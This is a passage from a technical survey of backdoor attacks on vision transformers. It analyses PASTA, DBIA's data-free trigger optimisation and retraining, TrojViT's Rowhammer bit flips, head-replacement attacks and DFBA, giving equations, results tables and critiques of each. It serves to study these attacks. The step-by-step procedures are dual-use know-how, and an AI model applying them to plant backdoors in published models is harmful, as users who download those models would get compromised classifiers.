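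PASTA goes further, because its trigger works in patches that the network would normally have little reason to attend to. Liu and colleagues trained the trigger and the network together and penalised any difference between the attention maps of clean and stamped pictures. With the trigger in the top left corner, that difference on ImageNet was 0.37, against 2.69 for a BadNets patch and 8.89 for BadViT. These figures use a different scale from the table above. Averaged over all 196 trigger positions, the attack still succeeded on 97.70% of pictures. Clean accuracy was 73.38%, about four percentage points below the clean model's. Liu and colleagues write that it "remains unclear how the trigger pattern is captured".

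Part of the explanation may be that an attention map records only the weights $a_{ij}$, while a token passes on the product $a_{ij}v_j$. A patch with 2% of the weight can contribute as much as one with 20% if its value vector is ten times as long. Liu and colleagues' maps also average over the heads in each layer, which could hide a change in a single head. PASTA's trigger still has to pass through attention to reach the class token, but it doesn't need an unusual share of the weights to do so.

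### A single direction that controls the backdoor

Karayalçin and colleagues looked for the trigger in the network's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. They ran pairs of pictures through backdoored ViTs, one clean and one stamped, and averaged the difference at each layer $l$:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{(l)}(x_i') - h^{(l)}(x_i)\right).$$

Here $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation for picture $x$, from either the class token alone or all tokens together. An average difference exists whether or not the network uses it, so they tested whether it does by adding $r$ to the activations of clean pictures and subtracting it from those of stamped ones. Across 33 models, adding the all-token version made the models assign 93.7% of clean pictures to the target class. Subtracting it restored the correct label for 53.8% of stamped pictures.

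A second intervention changed the weights. With $\hat r$ scaled to length 1, they replaced each matrix $W$ that writes into the shared stream of activations by

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r \hat r^{\top} W,$$

which prevents the layer from writing anything along $\hat r$. The mean attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. One direction out of several hundred was thus carrying most of the backdoor. The exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. In the model with 5% poisoned data, its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, so that backdoor may use more than one direction.

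This is strong causal evidence about where the backdoor resides, but it is weak evidence about attention in particular, because the intervention altered the patch embedding and the small networks between attention layers as well as the attention layers. Karayalçin and colleagues were not surprised by the result, because earlier work had found linear directions for many other concepts in transformers. They needed to know the trigger to compute the direction.

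The layer-by-layer results are more informative about attention's role. For a patch trigger, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but steering the class token alone worked only in later layers (the final few in DeiT-Small). Information about the trigger starts in a few patches, and attention passes it to the class token late. Faint triggers spread over the picture, including WaNet's warp and SSBA's hidden pattern, which differs from picture to picture, reached the class token sooner. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to every patch containing some sign of such a trigger, which lets each token detect it separately.

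The area a trigger covers does not determine which group it belongs to. A blended cartoon covers the whole picture but behaved like a patch trigger, probably because each image patch contains a different piece of the cartoon and the network has to learn many local features. The difference between the groups also held for Swin-Small, so it does not require attention across the whole picture.

Adversarial examples showed a similar division. Karayalçin and colleagues slightly altered clean CIFAR-100 pictures to cause errors. When the backdoor used a warp, the pictures that ended up in the target class had often moved along the backdoor direction. With a BadNets patch, they did so only weakly, and only in the last layers.

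### How far the evidence reaches

Backdoors do not require attention, since convolutional networks and ResMLP also learn them. Attention may still contribute to the vulnerability by making features learned from clean data more responsive to triggers. Only the replacement experiment tests this directly. Its results are in the expected direction for all three attacks, but the loss of accuracy may explain an unknown part of the effect.

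There is better evidence that an attacker can use attention to strengthen a trigger. When Zheng and colleagues changed only the weight of the attention objective, both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean inputs rose. The bright spots on many backdoored transformers' attention maps are weaker evidence, because the WaNet, AIBA and PASTA attacks succeed without them. The spots may be a by-product of the trigger's design.

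None of these studies trained matched networks, with and without attention, entirely on poisoned data at a series of low poisoning rates. Subramanya and colleagues' altered ViT-Small would be a natural starting point. If it needed many more poisoned images than the original to learn the same patch, attention would be a cause of vulnerability in the setting where most poisoning attacks take place.

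## The first data-free attack on vision transformers

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker adds pictures to the training data. In November 2021, Lv and colleagues considered an attacker who has a trained vision transformer but none of its training data. Their attack, DBIA ("data-free backdoor injection attack"), optimises a trigger to attract the model's attention and then retrains a small share of the weights on unrelated pictures. It planted a backdoor in all three transformers they tried, although in two of the six experiments the trigger failed on more than a fifth of the test pictures. Lv and colleagues published a version at ICME, a multimedia conference, in 2023.

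### An attacker with the weights but not the data

A developer can publish a model and still keep its training data private. Lv and colleagues give financial data and patient information as examples. A hospital might release a network that reads scans while privacy rules prevent it from releasing the scans. Companies may also keep data secret for commercial reasons. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* notes that the largest dataset used to train the original ViT was proprietary.

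Developers sometimes publish a few test samples to show what a model can do. *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by largely the same group, argues that these samples are usually too few for planting a backdoor. A network trained on a handful of examples overfits to them and loses much of what it had learned.

Public model collections suit an attacker without data. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *DF-LoGiT* that people who download a model neither control nor see its training. The attacker only has to distribute the altered weights.

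The Trojaning Attack of 2018 had already avoided the need for the original data by using the model to generate substitute pictures for every class. Lv and colleagues considered this too much computation for large models, since an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes. They instead used existing pictures from another dataset, known as surrogate data.

### Why unrelated pictures would normally ruin the model

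The attacker can stamp the surrogate pictures with the trigger and label them all "matchstick". But for the unstamped pictures there may be no correct label at all, because a photograph of a face, say, belongs to none of the categories the model knows. The attacker therefore has to drop the clean-picture term from the usual backdoor objective, which leaves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x'_n),\, y_t\big),$$

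where $x'_n$ is the $n$-th stamped surrogate picture. A network that answers "matchstick" only when it detects the square makes this sum small. So does a network that answers "matchstick" to everything. Since every training picture contains the square, nothing in the data favours the useful solution over the useless one.

Lv, Yue and colleagues later applied ordinary BadNets training to two ImageNet classifiers, a ViT and the convolutional network VGG16, using stamped photographs of celebrities' faces. The attack success rates were 99.95% and 100%, but both networks' accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 0.1%. A network would get the same score by giving every picture the same label, because ImageNet has 1,000 equally common classes.

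To guard against this collapse, DBIA designs the trigger so that the surrogate background has little influence on training, and it limits which weights can change and by how much.

### Drawing attention away from the background

In the first stage the attacker leaves the model alone and changes only the trigger. The attacker stamps the current pattern $t$ on all the surrogate pictures, computes where the model's attention falls, and adjusts the pattern's pixels by gradient descent to solve

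$$\min_t \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert A(x'_n) - A^{*} \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $A(x'_n)$ is the attention map for a stamped picture, and $A^{*}$ is the desired map, with the value 1 on the trigger and 0 on the background. The loss is small when the trigger gets a lot of attention and the background gets little. Softmax weights add up to 1, so several trigger patches cannot all reach the value 1 unless the map is rescaled, but optimizing toward this target still shifts attention toward the trigger. The loss uses no class labels, so the attack can use unrelated pictures.

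For ViT and DeiT, Lv and colleagues computed the map by attention rollout, a method that combines the attention weights of successive blocks:

$$\tilde A_l = (A_l + I)\,\tilde A_{l-1}.$$

The matrix $A_l$ contains the attention weights of block $l$. The identity matrix $I$ is there because a block adds its output to each token's previous vector instead of replacing it. The product estimates how much each patch has contributed to the class token by the last block. Swin has no class token, so they used its last block's attention weights directly.

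Lv and colleagues reason that the trigger should be the only thing the model learns from during the later retraining. A single training step shows why that would protect accuracy. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix $W$, and the attacker trains on a stamped surrogate picture whose input vector at that layer is $h_s$. Gradient descent changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g\, h_s^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For any other picture, with input vector $h$, the output then changes by

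$$-\eta\, g\,\big(h_s^{\top} h\big).$$

The side effect on another picture is proportional to the overlap between the two vectors. If $h_s$ mostly reflects the background, it overlaps with the vectors of many ordinary photographs, and the step pushes those photographs towards "matchstick" as well. If it mostly reflects the trigger, it overlaps mainly with the vectors of other stamped pictures, which is what the attacker needs.

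### Retraining a small part of the network

The second stage connects the trigger to the target class. The attacker retrains only the neurons with the largest sums of absolute weights in the linear layers that follow self-attention in the last block. Lv and colleagues expect these neurons to have the most influence on the answer. In their experiments, the neurons held less than 6% of the model's weights.

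They also limited how far each of those weights could move. If $\theta_i^0$ is a weight's original value, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(f_\theta(x'_n) - y_t\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\theta_i - \theta_i^0| \le \varepsilon\,|\theta_i^0|$$

for the selected weights and keeps all the others fixed. The method is projected gradient descent, familiar from the search for adversarial examples, except that here the limit applies to weights and not to pixels. The limit was fairly loose. A weight could triple, or keep its size and change sign. Freezing the rest of the network may therefore have done more to preserve accuracy than the limit did.

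Retraining ends when the model assigns more than 99% of the stamped surrogate pictures to the target class.

### Results on three transformers

Lv and colleagues attacked ViT, DeiT and Swin models that classified ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures. For ImageNet, they used published models and took 2,000 random pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set as surrogate data. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned the ImageNet models and took 2,000 surrogate pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, leaving out any that belonged to a CIFAR-10 category. The target class was "matchstick" for ImageNet and "truck" for CIFAR-10. The trigger was the 48-pixel square described earlier, which covered 4.59% of the picture.

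In the table, "real" pictures are test pictures from the model's own task. The last column gives the ratio of attention on the trigger to attention on the background.

| Task and network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success, surrogate pictures | Success, real pictures | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT | 80.90% | 78.75% | 99.98% | 79.25% | 7.20 |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 82.72% | 81.57% | 100.00% | 97.38% | 15.16 |
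| ImageNet, Swin | 82.36% | 81.10% | 99.15% | 98.20% | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 99.35% | 96.64% | 100.00% | 99.94% | 4.74 |
| CIFAR-10, DeiT | 97.82% | 96.12% | 100.00% | 99.90% | 18.45 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin | 98.40% | 95.52% | 99.06% | 73.37% | 1.79 |

The paper's attacks succeeded on average 91.61% of the time on ImageNet and 91.07% on CIFAR-10, but the results were uneven. Four of the six attacks succeeded more than 97% of the time, while the other two reached only 79.25% and 73.37%. The hardest network to attack depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, the success rate was lowest against ViT and highest against Swin, and on CIFAR-10 the order was reversed.

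Clean accuracy fell by 1.15 to 2.15 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1.70 to 2.88 on CIFAR-10. These losses are small in absolute terms, but the original models made very few mistakes on CIFAR-10. The ViT's errors there rose about fivefold, from 65 to 336 per 10,000 pictures. Someone who commissions a new model may have nothing to compare its accuracy with, but Alice downloads a published model, and Bob has probably stated its accuracy on a standard test. If she runs that test herself, a shortfall of two or three points could reveal the attack.

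As with DeiT, the trigger did not favour "matchstick" on ViT or Swin until the attacker changed the weights. Zheng and colleagues criticise DBIA for doing nothing during trigger design to raise the target class's score. Their own attack, TrojViT, does this and has a higher success rate on DeiT-Small, but its trigger put 31.23% of pictures in the target class before they changed any weights. TrojViT is therefore partly an adversarial example, so DBIA is a purer test of whether retraining can plant a backdoor in a transformer.

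### How much the attention trigger contributes

The table shows little sign that a higher attention ratio brings a higher success rate, as it should if DBIA works by attracting attention. On ImageNet, Swin had by far the lowest ratio and the highest success rate. Lv and colleagues measured Swin's attention differently, which makes it hard to compare with ViT and DeiT, but the pattern is no clearer within a single network. ViT's ratio was higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but its success rate was 20 points lower. Swin's ratio was higher on CIFAR-10, but its success rate was lower there. Only DeiT had a higher success rate on the dataset where its ratio was higher.

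The ratio is also hard to interpret. If it compares total attention on the trigger with total attention on the background, ViT's 7.20 means the trigger received 88% of the attention. If it compares averages per patch, the trigger's nine patches received only about 26%.

Lv and colleagues did not repeat the attack with a plain or random square in place of the optimised one, which would have directly tested whether the optimisation was necessary. They also did not separately test the choice of neurons or the limit on weight changes. Their results therefore show that the whole procedure works, but not which parts of it are necessary.

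In the follow-up, Lv, Yue and colleagues planted backdoors in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, again with surrogate data, and compared a fixed four-colour square trigger with one optimised by the Trojaning Attack's method. When the square covered 1.56% of the picture, optimisation raised the success rate from 51.97% to 90.77%. When it covered 4.79%, close to the area of DBIA's trigger, optimisation raised the rate only from 93.52% to 94.79%. This suggests that a trigger as large as DBIA's may not need much optimisation if the retraining method is good enough. The evidence is indirect, though, because the network was convolutional and the optimisation did not target attention.

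### The test on convolutional networks

Lv and colleagues also tried DBIA on two convolutional ImageNet classifiers, with CIFAR-10 as surrogate data, but it worked badly. On ResNet-50, clean accuracy had fallen from 73.90% to 61.55% by the time the attack success rate reached 33.65%. On VGG19, clean accuracy had fallen from 71.65% to 53.65% at a success rate of 33.20%.

Convolutional networks of this kind have no attention weights, so an attention map has to be computed another way. Lv and colleagues mention Grad-CAM, which uses the derivatives of a class's score with respect to a late convolutional layer to highlight the regions of a picture on which the score depends. They conclude that DBIA failed mainly because convolutional networks are less interpretable than transformers.

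This argument has some merit. A transformer's attention weights are part of its computation, so a trigger that raises its own weight increases its share of what the class token receives. A Grad-CAM map is an explanation computed afterwards, so a pattern can brighten the map without dominating the features that the last layers use. If that happens, retraining will also connect the background to the target class.

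Two later experiments support the weaker claim that such maps are a poor guide to triggers in convolutional networks. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* reports that explanation maps clearly highlighted the trigger in backdoored transformers, but that in convolutional networks the most strongly highlighted region missed the trigger even when the attack had worked. The experimenters used different mapping techniques for the two architectures, which may explain some of the difference. Lv, Yue and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a ResNet-18 whose backdoor worked almost every time, using 200 pictures stamped with the trigger. Grad-CAM found the trigger in only 44% of the pictures, even though they counted it as found whenever the highlighted region covered more than 30% of it.

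But a poor map explains only why this particular method failed. The Trojaning Attack had backdoored convolutional networks without their training data three years earlier, and Lv, Yue and colleagues did so again on VGG16, a slightly smaller version of VGG19. Their attack needs no attention map. Its training includes surrogate pictures without the trigger, and it penalises the altered model when its outputs on these pictures differ from the original model's. The original model's outputs take the place of the missing labels. The trigger succeeded on 99.31% of real pictures, and accuracy fell by only 0.36 points.

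This attack also used a larger trigger than DBIA and retrained nearly the whole network, so it does not isolate the reason for DBIA's failure. But it rules out the idea that convolutional networks resist data-free attacks in general. The same method reached 100% on the ImageNet ViT, compared with 79.25% for DBIA, so DBIA's weaker result there was not due to a limit in the transformer either.

### How unrelated the surrogate data were

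"Data-free" in this literature means that the attacker has no access to the model's training or test data. Lv, Yue and colleagues took the term from research on transferring knowledge between networks. The attacker still needs other pictures, so Shen and colleagues do not count DBIA as truly data-free. The looser meaning is good enough for the scenario with Bob, Eve and Alice, because Eve can collect 2,000 pictures from the internet in an afternoon.

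A more serious concern is that the surrogate pictures may have been related to the model's task. For the CIFAR-10 models, Lv and colleagues removed surrogate pictures from overlapping categories to make the attack data-free. They took no such step for ImageNet, although the surrogate pictures came from CIFAR-10, which includes dogs, cats, birds, ships and trucks, and ImageNet has many categories of each. The labels could not have helped, since the attack overwrites them all with "matchstick", but the pictures might have, because the attacker optimised the trigger and retrained the weights against backgrounds that resemble the real ones.

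Lv, Yue and colleagues measured this kind of advantage for their own attack. With ImageNet pictures as surrogate data, the ViT lost 0.02 points of accuracy and VGG16 lost 0.05. With faces, or composites of four faces, they lost between 0.34 and 0.82 points. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in every case. If DBIA behaves similarly, the overlap slightly raised its ImageNet accuracy figures but is not why the attack works. The CIFAR-10 experiments also suggest that DBIA doesn't depend on overlap, since it succeeded almost perfectly on ViT and DeiT without any shared categories.

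### What the attacker cannot measure

Eve has no real test pictures, so she can check her trigger only on surrogate ones. In all six experiments, the success rate on surrogate pictures was above 99%, because that was the stopping condition. On real pictures, the rate was 20.73 points lower for the ImageNet ViT and 25.69 points lower for the CIFAR-10 Swin, while it differed by less than three points for the other four models, and Eve could not have told whether her model was one with a large gap.

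One possible cause is picture quality. CIFAR pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging them to 224 by 224 makes them blurry. Sharp ImageNet photographs contain more detail, which could draw the model's attention away from the trigger. That might explain the ViT's result, but not Swin's on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate and real pictures had the same low resolution.

Eve also cannot measure how much accuracy the model has lost, which matters at least as much because a victim would notice a badly damaged model. She can estimate the damage by running the original and altered models on clean surrogate pictures and comparing their outputs. When Lv, Yue and colleagues did this for DBIA on a ViT, the average cosine similarity (1 would mean outputs in exactly the same proportions) was 0.931 on surrogate pictures and 0.926 on ImageNet, so the surrogate pictures gave a good estimate of the similarity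 on real ones, at least for this model. But Lv and colleagues report choosing their limit on weight changes because the attack performed well with it in their evaluation. If that evaluation included real test pictures, they had information that their attacker lacks.

### Repetition and reporting

Each task had only one target class, and the paper gives one result for each of the six combinations of network and task. The hidden-trigger experiments on ViT-Base showed that success can depend heavily on the classes involved, but these six results are not enough to tell whether DBIA's success varies as much. The differences between ViT, DeiT and Swin are particularly uncertain, because another target class might have changed their order.

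The paper is also inconsistent about the share of weights that the attack changed in the ImageNet Swin, giving 0.03% in the results table and 0.30% in the text. Both figures are far below the 2.01% for DeiT and the 2.68% for ViT, but the tenfold difference matters to anyone who wants to know how few weights a backdoor requires. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed 5.90% of Swin's weights, the largest share of all, and was the least successful.

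Later papers quote DBIA's results more often than they reproduce them. Zheng and colleagues list it in a comparison on DeiT-Small with a success rate of 97.38% and an accuracy loss of 1.15 points. Both numbers match the original DeiT result to the second decimal, although their clean model was more than three points less accurate. Wang, Wang and Jing also report 97.38% in their comparison on DeiT-Base. An exact match on different models is very unlikely if the attack was run again, so these tables should not count as independent confirmation. The 2023 follow-up gives stronger support for the basic finding because it used surrogate faces and a different training method to plant a backdoor in a ViT, though it comes from largely the same group as DBIA.

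## What each attack costs and how often it succeeds

Lv and colleagues presented DBIA as a data-free attack that needs little computation, and compared its running time with those of two older attacks. Later researchers cut the time from minutes to milliseconds, while others measured the effort by the number of weights an attacker has to change. Some of the published figures are estimates or come from earlier papers, so the attacks are harder to compare than they appear in the tables. One very fast attack on convolutional networks failed completely when researchers tried it on a vision transformer.

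### Three running times on DeiT

The comparison uses DeiT with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. BadNets here means retraining the whole model on its own training data with stamped pictures mixed in. The Trojaning Attack uses the model to reconstruct a picture for every class, then retrains it on those pictures. Generating each picture or trigger takes 100 optimisation steps, and retraining takes 20 passes through the data.

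| Attack | Needs the training data | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Yes | $O(m)$ | 164 s |
| Trojaning Attack | No | $O(m + (l+1)n)$ | 83,247 s |
| DBIA | No | $O(\alpha m + n)$ | 166 s |

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means that the computation required grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The computation needed to retrain all the weights is $m$, and the computation needed to generate one picture by optimisation is $n$. The number of classes is $l$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the weights that DBIA retrains, at most 6%. BadNets only retrains the model, so it requires $m$. The Trojaning Attack generates $l$ pictures and one trigger before it retrains all the weights. DBIA generates only the trigger and retrains a small part of the model.

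By these figures, the Trojaning Attack takes 23 hours and DBIA less than three minutes, so the Trojaning Attack takes about 500 times as long. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of classes. With ten classes and the same time per picture, the Trojaning Attack would take about 1,077 seconds by the formula, only six and a half times as long as DBIA.

### What the formulas predict

Lv and colleagues probably estimated the Trojaning Attack's time by timing one generated picture and multiplying. If retraining takes 164 seconds, 83,083 seconds remain for the attack's 1,001 generated pictures, or exactly 83 seconds each. A real run of 23 hours is unlikely to average a whole number of seconds per picture, and the column of times is headed "Estimated".

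The estimate may still be about right. In the 2023 follow-up, Lv, Yue and colleagues tried to run the Trojaning Attack on their own machine but could not match its published success rate and accuracy, so they quoted the original times for a face-recognition network. These were 5,000 minutes to reconstruct the pictures, 12.7 for the trigger and 218 for retraining. Reconstruction took 96% of the total there too.

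The formula fits DBIA less well. DBIA retrained 2.01% of DeiT's weights, so the prediction is

$$\alpha m + n = 0.0201 \cdot 164 + 83 \approx 86 \text{ seconds},$$

about half of the 166 seconds in the table. The missing 80 seconds probably come from the assumption that every weight costs the same to retrain. Each picture has to pass through the whole network before the attacker can compute the loss, however few weights change afterwards. This forward pass typically accounts for about a third of the work in a training step, so freezing 98% of the weights saves far less than 98% of the time. An attacker could save more by computing the frozen blocks' outputs once and storing them.

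The formula also leaves out how long the model takes to learn the trigger. In their main ImageNet experiments, Lv and colleagues retrained each model only until the trigger worked, which took 16 seconds for DeiT, 60 for Swin and 449 for ViT. ViT took 28 times as long as DeiT, although the attack retrained a similar share of its weights. Lv and colleagues attribute DeiT's speed to the large share of attention that its trigger received. DeiT's trigger did receive the largest share on both datasets, and DeiT was the fastest on both, but on ImageNet Swin finished sooner than ViT even though its trigger received a much smaller share.

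The 164 seconds for BadNets must refer to retraining on a small set of pictures. Twenty passes over 2,000 pictures, the number DBIA used, in that time would mean processing 244 pictures per second. At that speed, 20 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would take about 29 hours. An attacker who only poisons a dataset doesn't have to train the model, because the victim does it.

The table compares how long the attacks take but gives no success rate for BadNets or the Trojaning Attack on DeiT, so a reader cannot tell whether the slower attack produces a better backdoor.

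Lv, Yue and colleagues later reported both the time and the success rate of attacks on a ViT. DBIA took 30.13 minutes and succeeded on 79.25% of pictures, while their new attack took 3.58 minutes and succeeded on 100%. The DBIA figures seem to mix old and new measurements. The success rate is the same as in the 2021 paper, and so is the accuracy of 78.75% (the new baseline of 80.65% minus the stated loss of 1.90 points). The time is about four times the 449 seconds reported in 2021, perhaps because it includes designing the trigger.

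Running time also depends on choices that have little to do with the method. In the follow-up's main experiment, the new attack took 71.6 minutes on a ViT, 20 times as long as in the comparison with DBIA. The success rate was 100% in both experiments, and the longer run reduced the accuracy loss only from 0.43 to 0.34 points.

### Changing a few hundred weights

Zheng and colleagues measure the attacker's effort by the number of weights changed rather than in seconds. In one of their scenarios, the attacker cannot replace the model file and has to alter the weights while they are in a server's memory. This can be done with Rowhammer, a hardware attack that reads neighbouring memory cells very often, in a particular pattern, to flip a stored bit. Each additional bit takes more work, so their attack, TrojViT, is designed to change as few as possible.

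Once the trigger is ready, the attacker takes 384 pictures from the model's test data and trains a small set of weights in the last attention layer and the final classification layer. When lowering the loss on clean pictures conflicts with lowering it on stamped pictures, the attacker removes the conflicting part of the update. After each round, the attacker drops from the set the weights that barely changed, until only those that matter for the backdoor remain.

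Zheng and colleagues tested TrojViT and five earlier attacks on DeiT-Small, which had a clean accuracy of 79.47% before any attack. TBT and ProFlip are bit-flipping attacks designed for convolutional networks. The "trigger alone" column gives the share of pictures stamped with the trigger that the untampered model put in the target class.

| Attack | Trigger alone | Success after the attack | Clean accuracy after the attack | Weights changed |
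|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 0.09% | 94.69% | 68.96% | 384 |
| ProFlip | 0.08% | 95.87% | 70.54% | 320 |
| DBIA | 0.08% | 97.38% | 78.32% | 0.44 million |
| Hidden-trigger poisoning | 0.02% | 61.40% | 77.78% | 0.23 million |
| Poisoning, after Doan and colleagues | 0.05% | 98.53% | 77.48% | 0.41 million |
| TrojViT | 31.23% | 99.96% | 79.19% | 213 |

DeiT-Small has about 22 million weights, and TrojViT changed roughly one in 100,000 of them by flipping 880 bits in the computer's memory. With a stricter rule for dropping weights, Zheng and colleagues reduced this to 84 weights and 345 bits, and the attack still succeeded on 99.64% of pictures.

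The other rows may not be directly comparable. DBIA's success rate and accuracy loss match the figures first published for a different DeiT. The number of changed weights fits the same explanation, because 2.01% of 22 million is 0.44 million. The 61.40% for hidden-trigger poisoning equals the rate Subramanya and colleagues reported for ViT-Base, which is about four times as large as DeiT-Small. Their rate for ViT-Small, which is about the size of DeiT-Small, was 56.2%. The 61.40% rate also applies to only one source class at a time.

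When Zheng and colleagues tested TrojViT's components, a version with a compact trigger had the same success rate as TBT and changed the same number of weights and bits, but its clean accuracy was 74.96%, six points higher than TBT's. One of the two accuracies may be a misprint, so TBT, the older method, could reduce clean accuracy less than the table shows.

TrojViT's trigger is partly an adversarial example, so changing the 213 weights accounts for only about 69 percentage points of its success rate. Results on larger models are better evidence that a few hundred weights can hold a backdoor. On ViT-Base, DeiT-Base and Swin-Base, the trigger alone put only 6% to 7% of ImageNet pictures in the target class. After Zheng and colleagues changed between 245 and 292 weights, that share rose to between 98.7% and 99.0%.

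Needing only a small number of changes helps an attacker who has to flip bits in a running machine. It matters less to Eve, who republishes a whole file and can change a million weights as easily as a hundred. Anyone who has the original file's checksum could detect either change. TrojViT also requires pictures from the model's own task, which DBIA's attacker does not have. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that TrojViT needs no training data, but it isn't data-free in Lv and colleagues' sense.

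### Training with fewer or unrelated pictures

The running time of the surrogate-data attack in the 2023 follow-up to DBIA depended mainly on the number of pictures. With 162,770 pictures of faces, the attack took 71.85 hours on a ViT.

Lv, Yue and colleagues therefore discarded redundant pictures. Within each batch, they repeatedly chose the picture least similar to the one chosen before it, judging similarity by both the pixels and the model's outputs. When they kept only 2% of the faces, the attack took 1.19 hours and still succeeded on 100% of test pictures. Clean accuracy was 78.59%, compared with 78.68% when they used all the faces. Selecting the pictures took 18 seconds. They varied only the share of pictures kept, so the comparison doesn't show whether a random 2% would have worked as well.

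During training, the attack also adjusted the balance between planting the backdoor and preserving the original model's outputs, giving more weight to whichever goal was behind. With a fixed balance, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 lost 13.70 points of accuracy. With the adjustment, it lost about one point, and the attack's success rate rose slightly. The attacker can measure progress on both goals using surrogate pictures, so the adjustment needs no real data.

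Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning and Malicious Injection*, left the victim's weights mostly untrained and replaced one attention head. Their attacker trains a tiny transformer with a single head to do one thing, detect the trigger. The attacker then removes the same head position from every layer of the victim model, along with the parts of the later layers that belong to it, and puts the tiny transformer in the gap. Its output goes only to the target class. If $p_t$ is the model's score for that class and $a$ is the contribution of the new head, a stamped picture gets the score

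$$\tilde p_t = p_t + a,$$

while the scores of all other classes stay the same. A large enough $a$ makes the target class win.

The attack succeeded on at least 99.55% of stamped inputs in every test, but the loss in accuracy varied much more. On CIFAR-10, ViT-Base lost 5.03 points and the larger ViT-Large lost 0.29. Removing the old head accounted for 4.97 of the points ViT-Base lost. Larger models with more heads lose less accuracy when one is removed.

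Zhao and colleagues normally trained the new head on 20% of the original training data, but 1% was enough for a 100% success rate. In one test, a head trained on traffic signs also reached 100% in a CIFAR-10 model, with a clean accuracy of 93.43%. They still list a data-free version as future work. One obstacle is that they choose which head to remove by testing each candidate on validation pictures. An attacker without real pictures could easily choose badly. On ViT-Base, the best choice lowered accuracy by 4.97 points and the worst lowered it by 24.37.

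Zhao and colleagues' claim that the attack keeps the model's architecture is also doubtful. To isolate the new head, they split each normalisation step into three parts that rescale their features separately. Standard transformer code rescales all the features together, and no choice of weights can make it rescale the three parts separately. The attacker would therefore have to supply altered code along with the weights, and a victim who loaded the weights into a standard program would run a different model.

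### A path of single neurons in convolutional networks

In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Cao, Jia and colleagues introduced DFBA, which uses no images. It edits the weights of one neuron in each layer so that these neurons form a path from the trigger to the target class.

The neuron in the first layer acts as a switch. The attacker sets its weights to zero everywhere outside the trigger area, so the rest of the picture cannot affect it. The trigger then follows directly from the remaining weights: each pixel takes its highest value where the weight is positive and its lowest value where the weight is negative. With a suitable offset, the switch gives

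$$s(x) = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda - \sum_{i} |w_i|\,|x_i - t_i|\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is a pixel of the picture, $t_i$ is the trigger's value there, $w_i$ is the weight, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. If the trigger is present, every difference is zero and the switch outputs $\lambda$. An ordinary picture almost always differs from the trigger by enough to make the output zero.

Each later neuron on the path takes input only from the neuron before it and multiplies that value by a constant $\gamma$. After $k$ such layers, the signal is $\lambda\gamma^k$ for a stamped picture and zero for a clean one. The last layer adds the signal to the target class's score and subtracts it from the others.

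Cao and colleagues tested their attack on ten combinations of dataset and network, all convolutional or fully connected, and its success rate was 100% in each. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than one percentage point on the smaller datasets and by 2.62 and 2.68 points on two ImageNet ResNets, because the attack repurposes one neuron in each layer. Editing a network took less than a second without a graphics card. With one, editing the larger ImageNet network took 0.07 seconds. Cao and colleagues named transformers as a subject for future work.

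### Why the same edits fail in a transformer

Shen and colleagues adapted the method to DeiT-Small with as few changes as possible. They put the switch in the layer that turns patches into tokens, and rewired one neuron in each of the 12 blocks to amplify the switch's signal. Clean accuracy fell from 79.83% to 2.12%, and the attack success rate was 0%.

The original method depends on making each neuron on a path through a convolutional network take input only from the one before it, so that the signal reaches the output undisturbed. In a vision transformer, the switch responds to the trigger in one patch's token, but the network predicts the label from the class token. The rewired neurons belong to the small networks that process each token separately, so they can amplify a signal within a token but cannot move it to another. Only attention can move it between tokens, and the transferred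 method leaves the attention weights unchanged.

Global mixing therefore disperses the trigger's signal before it can accumulate in the class token. With equal attention to all tokens, a single trigger patch contributes only about 0.5% of the average. Shen and colleagues measured how well the class token distinguished clean pictures from stamped ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The score stayed near 0.5 in every block.

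Accuracy falls for a related reason. Other parts of the network also write ordinary information about the picture into the coordinate that carries the trigger's signal, and the rewired neurons repeatedly amplify this information. Transformers also rescale each token between layers, so one inflated coordinate probably shrinks the rest.

The failure is strong evidence against copying this method unchanged. Shen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own attack, which could have biased the result, but they chose the switch channel in a way that should have favoured the older method. They also tried random channels and several amplification strengths, and it still failed. However, they tested only DeiT-Small, and their version let other neurons write into the signal's coordinate, which Cao and colleagues had prevented. A more thorough adaptation might have done better.

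The result is consistent with the success of poisoning, because training can adjust the attention weights to carry the trigger's signal to the class token, whereas an attacker who edits the weights directly has to make those adjustments by hand.

### Editing the attention as well

Shen and colleagues built such a route in DF-LoGiT, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The attack uses no images or training. The attacker derives a patch-sized trigger from the weights of an attention head in the first block, and strengthens the head's response so that the class token attends strongly to the trigger. Further edits copy the evidence of the trigger into one coordinate of the class token.

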